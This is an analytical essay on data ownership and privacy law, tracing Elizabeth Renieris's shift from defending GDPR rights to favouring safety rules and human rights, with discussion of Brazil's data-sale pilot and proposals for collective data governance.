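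Companies would still collect data and use it to influence people, so the objection about power remains. Cofone's point about incentives also holds, since a company would owe the same tax however well it protected the data. A tax on targeted advertising might reduce tracking a little by making other kinds of advertising relatively cheaper. But the dividend would grow with the amount of targeting, so people who received it might come to oppose limits on tracking. Speaking about data ownership, Tisné warned the panel that the financial motive would create powerful interest groups and skew data infrastructure towards profit. A public dividend could turn voters into such a group.

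### Brazil's pilot

Brazil has come closest to a national test of these predictions. In April 2025 the state-owned technology company Dataprev (2025) announced a scheme with DrumWave, a Californian company that values and monetises data. Kaiser is DrumWave's chief evangelist and board advisor. The two companies promised citizens a form of digital minimum income and "data savings accounts" that would earn compound interest.

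The pilot itself is more modest. Daros's *In a world first, Brazilians will soon be able to sell their digital data* describes a small group of people with payroll loans, which borrowers repay through automatic wage deductions. When they apply for a new loan, a digital wallet collects the data in the contract and companies can bid for it. Users can opt out. According to Marketplace's *Brazil wants its consumers to control their digital data by monetizing it* (2025), they decide whether to sell and for how much.

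In June 2025 a spokesperson described the project as being at an "embryonic stage", according to Global Government Forum's *Brazilian pilot explores letting citizens control* (2025). Dataprev and DrumWave promised to present results after the first stage, but no prices, take-up figures or results appear to be public, so the prediction of low payments remains untested in Brazil. Daros puts the global data market at $4 billion, with growth to more than $40 billion expected by 2034. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is 50 cents each per year now and about $5 in 2034. The market figure appears to leave out most advertising revenue, but these payments would still be far below a minimum income.

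The choice of participants is relevant to the prediction about who sells first, because people who take out payroll loans usually need money. Pedro Bastos, a researcher at Data Privacy Brazil, warned that vulnerable people "will say yes, and this might be used against them". He also said that half the country could not read, which seems too high. The survey that Global Government Forum cites classes 29% of Brazilians aged 15 to 64 as functionally illiterate and another 36% as having only elementary literacy. Many people in these groups would still struggle to understand the terms of a data sale.

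This pilot would not show whether poorer people sell their data more readily than richer ones, because everyone in it is a borrower. High participation might only mean that users had not bothered to opt out. A better trial would recruit people with a range of incomes, offer them different prices and require each of them to opt in.

Fernandes (2026), in *Brazil is laying its data-market rails before writing the rules*, reports the launch of the Brazilian Data Exchange, where businesses license their databases to one another at set prices. Its founder, Bruno Aracaty, is DrumWave's chief revenue officer, and its first clients include retailers and financial firms. No law yet regulates the exchange, although Görgen (2026), in *Seu rosto como ativo?*, says that two bills on monetising personal data are advancing in Congress.

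A retailer could presumably earn money there from records of its customers' purchases without paying the customers. That would fit the prediction in Slate that companies would keep their power, but it is weak evidence, because companies sold databases to each other long before anyone proposed paying the people in them.

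## The rights she proposes instead, and her later criticism of data law

In 2020 Renieris wanted people to have rights over their data that last after they share it, like those Europeans already had under the GDPR. By 2023 she argued that the GDPR also fails to protect people, because it governs how companies handle data rather than how they treat people.

### How the GDPR differs from a sale

Suppose Paul, who lives in Lyon, lends his supermarket loyalty card to his sister, and she uses it to buy 60 bottles of wine for her wedding. If purchase histories were ordinary property, Paul could sell his to a data broker for €30. The broker could resell the history to a bank, which might refuse Paul a loan because he seems to drink heavily. Paul no longer owns the records and has no contract with the bank, so he has no obvious way to object.

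Under the GDPR, the supermarket must say why it collects the records and can't later use them for an incompatible purpose. If it collected them to award discounts, it would generally need Paul's consent to pass them to a bank for credit checks. This limit applies even if Paul never complains.

If the bank gets the records anyway, Paul can ask for a copy and find out where they came from, and the bank normally has a month to reply. He can have errors corrected and gaps filled, for instance with a note that his sister bought the wine. He can also object to the bank's use of the records. The bank must then stop using them to advertise to him. If it relies on its own business interests to justify another use, it must show compelling reasons to continue. He can also complain to the French regulator or go to court, and claim compensation for distress as well as lost money.

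These rights also make an outright sale hard to arrange. If a European broker paid Paul €30 for his records and relied on his consent, Paul could withdraw that consent the next morning, and the broker could no longer use what it had paid for. Custers and Malgieri (2022) argue in *Priceless data* that the fundamental right to data protection in EU law is at odds with trade in personal data. But the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the European Commission, as saying in June 2020 that digital citizens "need property rights over data".

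Renieris, Naik and Penn warned in Slate that without "fundamental legal rights" against those who control data, data ownership would erode control for the people who need it most. They blamed the failures of existing law on weak enforcement rather than weak rights. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, but *The GDPR Is Two Years Old*, a bulletin from the law firm ARE, found no significant punitive action in the first two years, especially against American companies. According to Fox Rothschild, Privacy International had similarly said in 2019 that Europe already had strong data rights and should now make them easy to use.

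This was a good answer to people who wanted ownership because existing rights worked badly. Owners also need courts and regulators to enforce their rights. But the answer implies that the GDPR would work if regulators enforced it properly, and Renieris later stopped believing that.

### From individual control to safety rules

On 13 April 2020, six days after the Slate essay, Renieris published an essay on Medium against personal data stores, which are online spaces where people keep their data and decide which companies may use it. According to *Personal information management systems*, supporters of these stores promise more privacy and a way for people to make money from their data. Verborgh (2020) wants every person to have one and compares it to a virtual drive to which only that person holds the keys. He thinks companies' race to harvest data is unsustainable and that people would share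 more data if they controlled it.

Renieris complained that "some of the best minds on cyber infrastructure" could offer nothing better than a way for people to hoard their data. As quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The future of data governance*, she called such approaches "hyper-individualistic", said they relied almost entirely on technical tools, and predicted that they "will get us nowhere".

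A data store leaves its owner a lot of work. If 40 apps each ask for five permissions, she has to make 200 decisions and understand what each company might do with the access she grants. Being able to refuse access also doesn't protect her if an employer will hire only people who open their stores. Verborgh's prediction that people would share more data could come true because of such pressure, as well as for the reason he gives.

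Renieris had not given up on individual rights, though. Two weeks earlier she had published "SSI? What we really need is full data portability", which appears in the Berkman Klein Center's list of her work. SSI stands for self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own digital credentials. Data portability, which lets people move their data between services, is also an individual right.

On the Stanford podcast in June 2020, she compared digital services to buildings. People walk into a building without checking that it is structurally sound or has the right permits, and she thought the same should be true online. "I shouldn't have to vet every second of my digital life," she said, as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center.

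Building codes work because an authority sets standards in advance and inspects the building before the public enters. They protect visitors who know nothing about engineering, and no visitor can waive the requirement for fire exits. Software is harder to inspect because a company can change its app every week. People also disagree about when an advertisement becomes manipulative, whereas everyone agrees that a building shouldn't collapse. Renieris can make this comparison without abandoning individual rights, because someone hurt by a falling ceiling can sue even if an inspector approved it.

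In the 2023 Singularity interview, she suggested more specific rules of this kind: safety standards for how companies build some products, closer scrutiny of mergers, and bans on certain technologies. All of these would apply before anyone was harmed.

### Why she thinks ownership starts in the wrong place

At RightsCon in July 2020, Renieris quoted Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar of "surveillance capitalism": "If we begin with the data, we've already lost." According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Renieris thought that people who ask who should own data, or what to call it, lose sight of the rights they have "separate and apart from what happens to our data". On this view, proposals for data ownership start from the wrong question, and campaigning for them makes it harder to ask a better one.

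*Beyond Data* extends this criticism to almost all modern privacy law. The IET, a professional body for engineers, quotes the opening of the first chapter, where Renieris complains that after more than half a century spent protecting data, "we have largely forgotten to protect people". She objects that data-centred law starts from how companies handle data rather than from what they do to people.

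In her summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, she traces the problem to the 1970s. The first data protection laws assumed that a known organisation kept records in a distinct database for a clear purpose, so people who were told about it could decide whether to agree. Now sensors, connected devices and machine learning systems collect data almost everywhere, and few companies can trace all the data they hold. She argues that the GDPR still relies on the old assumption.

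In the summary, Renieris also compares people who say we must "own our data" with lawmakers who regulate how companies collect, share and store it. She thinks both groups believe that people would be safe if they could only control their data. The claim in the publisher's description that laws on data ownership have failed people is odd, because hardly any such laws exist. Data ownership therefore has no record of failure comparable to that of data protection, so the case against it depends on the belief the two share.

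Chapter 6, "Against the Datafication of Life", gives a reason to doubt that belief. Datafication means turning what people do into data. Su's review, *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, quotes the chapter's description of a world that is increasingly "always on, sentient, observing" and able to manipulate thoughts and feelings. For example, a headset could track a woman's eyes and change an advertisement as soon as her gaze lingers on it. Even if she owned every record the headset made, it would have influenced her before she could decide whether to sell them.

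A company can also harm people while keeping their data secure. In her *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Financial Services* (2021), Renieris pointed out that an algorithm running on someone's phone can manipulate them even if no data leaves the phone. According to Su, Renieris argues in the book that large companies use privacy technologies to draw more data into their closed systems, which increases their power.

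Renieris gives synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, as an example of a way around the law. Suppose a recruitment company holds real job applications but is not allowed to use them to build a screening tool. It generates fictional applicants with similar careers and trains the tool on those. If no record relates to a real person, the training falls outside data protection law. The tool may still learn to reject people with gaps in their careers, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children.

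The gap in the law is narrower than this suggests. The GDPR applies when the company uses real applications to create the fictional ones, and again whenever the tool assesses an actual applicant, because both involve processing personal data. But it would not settle whether rejecting people for career gaps was unfair, which is mainly a matter for discrimination law. Renieris wants to use that law more. She told Singularity that if an AI tool discriminates in hiring, the existing rules should apply and the use of AI should be irrelevant.

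### Whether the 2020 and 2023 positions fit together

Renieris had argued in a co-written Slate article that ownership would take control away from people. In 2023 she told Singularity that individual control over data was "a complete fantasy", and that she struggled with her own privacy settings despite being a professional. In her summary of the book, she calls the GDPR's rights to access, correct, erase and transfer data "theoretical". Her later objection, that nobody could have control over their data, applies to the rights she had defended as well as to ownership.

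In April 2020 Renieris and Thea Anderson wrote that new technology "continues to evolve faster than the laws and norms that govern it", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Data Protection and Digital Infrastructure Before, During, and After a Pandemic* (2020). By 2023 she had changed her mind and thought this view encouraged governments to keep passing new laws when constitutions, human rights and civil rights law already applied.

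Her view changed gradually. In July 2020, in an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The GDPR at Two* (2020), she wrote that it might be too soon to say whether the GDPR had set "a global floor or a global ceiling", meaning whether other countries would build on it or copy it and stop there. In the Singularity interview, she worried that it was becoming a ceiling.

The two positions are compatible as judgements of the GDPR, which can protect people better than ownership would and still not protect them enough. Even in 2023, Renieris called Europe's efforts "laudable" and a federal privacy law in the United States "table stakes", meaning the minimum one should expect.

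Her explanations of what went wrong are harder to reconcile. Larger fines and better-funded regulators should fix the problem if it is weak enforcement, but if the law is protecting the wrong thing, they would mostly make companies more careful with data. Ari Waldman, a law professor quoted by the think tank CEPA, describes companies that audit themselves against vague standards and treat consent as a formality. This fits Renieris's later view, but it is also a failure of enforcement, since regulators could do more of the auditing. In the same article, the privacy specialist Ivana Bartoletti replies that people would have little protection without the GDPR, and a Dutch case against TikTok serves as an example of its success.

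In her later account, Renieris also gives the GDPR too little credit for rules that don't depend on individual control. The supermarket has to keep to the purpose it stated whether or not Paul knows about it, much as a builder has to follow the building code. Enforcing such duties more strictly would bring the GDPR closer to what she wanted in 2023.

She continued to oppose commodification. She told Congress in 2021 that digital identity schemes risked "turning identity into a commodity". A company that earns a fee each time it verifies someone has a reason to encourage more identity checks, including where nobody needed one before. In January 2022, she warned in *Amid the Hype over Web3, Informed Skepticism Is Critical* that Web3, a proposed version of the internet based on blockchain, "will have us sell ourselves".

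Renieris also testified that the facial recognition models behind identity checks need millions of images for training, and that debates about the privacy of these tools often ignore the people whose faces trained them. She asked for limits on when anyone could demand identification, and for a public identity system that did not have to make a profit. She did not propose that the people in the training images should own them or receive payment.

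### The case for collective governance

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that both sides of the argument over data ownership largely overlook the people affected by someone else's data. Large technology companies, she argues, collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another. They can then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features, including people who never gave them any data. Property-based reforms protect a person's interest in her own data by letting her sell it, and dignity-based reforms do so by giving her stronger rights over it.

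*Data as Property?* gives the example of people who tagged friends in online photos in 2009. They could not have known that by 2018 companies working for the police would use such information for facial recognition. Paying each of them a fair price, or giving them full rights over their own photos, would not have protected a stranger whom the software later picked out of a crowd.

The essay also criticizes dignity-based reform for offering no redistribution to people who see technology companies growing rich from their data, which helps explain why the idea of paying people for data remains popular. It adds that such reform may block useful projects, because public healthcare, housing and income support often require the state to collect data whether or not everyone agrees. The essay suggests models such as Barcelona's civic data trust, which gives residents more say over what the city collects,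 and census agencies, which collect data under strict rules on purpose and confidentiality.

RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy* (2021) likewise asks policymakers to move beyond "both personal property and dignitary rights". It proposes independent intermediaries that would represent people's combined interests in data and answer to them democratically. Viljoen signed it, as did Glen Weyl, who had earlier championed paying people for data as labour. Renieris is not listed as a signatory. The letter does not specify how people would choose these intermediaries. An intermediary that answers only to the people who supplied the data could also still neglect those who didn't, such as the stranger in the crowd.

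Renieris's safety rules answer part of Viljoen's objection. A ban on facial recognition in public places would protect the stranger no matter who had tagged which photo, just as a building code protects visitors as well as owners. At RightsCon, Renieris had also spoken of rights that people hold "individually, collectively and on a societal level".

But a building code only prevents dangerous buildings, and a city still has to decide whether it needs a hospital or a car park. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to make the equivalent decisions about data. Renieris comes closest to this in her testimony, where she asks for a public identity system with "civic and democratic values" and a wider range of people to help write its standards. In the Singularity interview, she mentions the right to benefit from scientific progress, which could justify collecting some health data for everyone's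 good. Neither proposal would determine who gets the money that companies make from data.

### Human rights law and private companies

*Beyond Data* ends by calling for a return to human rights, which has also drawn criticism. In her July 2023 review, Su, a law professor at the University of Toronto, agrees that existing human rights law applies to new technology but finds the book "light on details" about how it does. She points out that lawyers have always thought of rights as limits on state power. She also doubts that rights centred on individual autonomy can correct the inequalities of the digital economy, and asks who should own and control the companies.

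Her point about the state is a serious problem for Renieris, whose examples mostly involve private companies. States, rather than companies like Facebook, sign human rights treaties, so a woman manipulated by a headset usually can't sue its maker under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Her government may have a duty to protect her, but it would normally do so by passing a law that binds the company. The GDPR is such a law and gives effect to a fundamental right, yet Renieris thinks companies and regulators turned it into a technical exercise. The same could happen to a new law based on human rights.

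Renieris accepts that general rights need detailed rules to support them. She told Singularity that new technology may require changes to those rules, as long as the rules stay tied to the rights. She would also apply ordinary law to technology companies, so a therapy app would have to meet the standards for medical services. These laws already bind private companies, which avoids much of Su's objection, but then most of the practical protection would come from liability, discrimination and licensing law rather than from the general rights.

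The more general rights could still help legislators decide what to prohibit. Renieris thinks lawyers have neglected freedom of thought, for example, because until recently it was almost impossible to interfere with. A legislature could rely on it to ban employers from monitoring workers' emotions with software. The ban would bind employers directly and protect workers regardless of who owned the records or whether the software used their faces, their typing or synthetic data.
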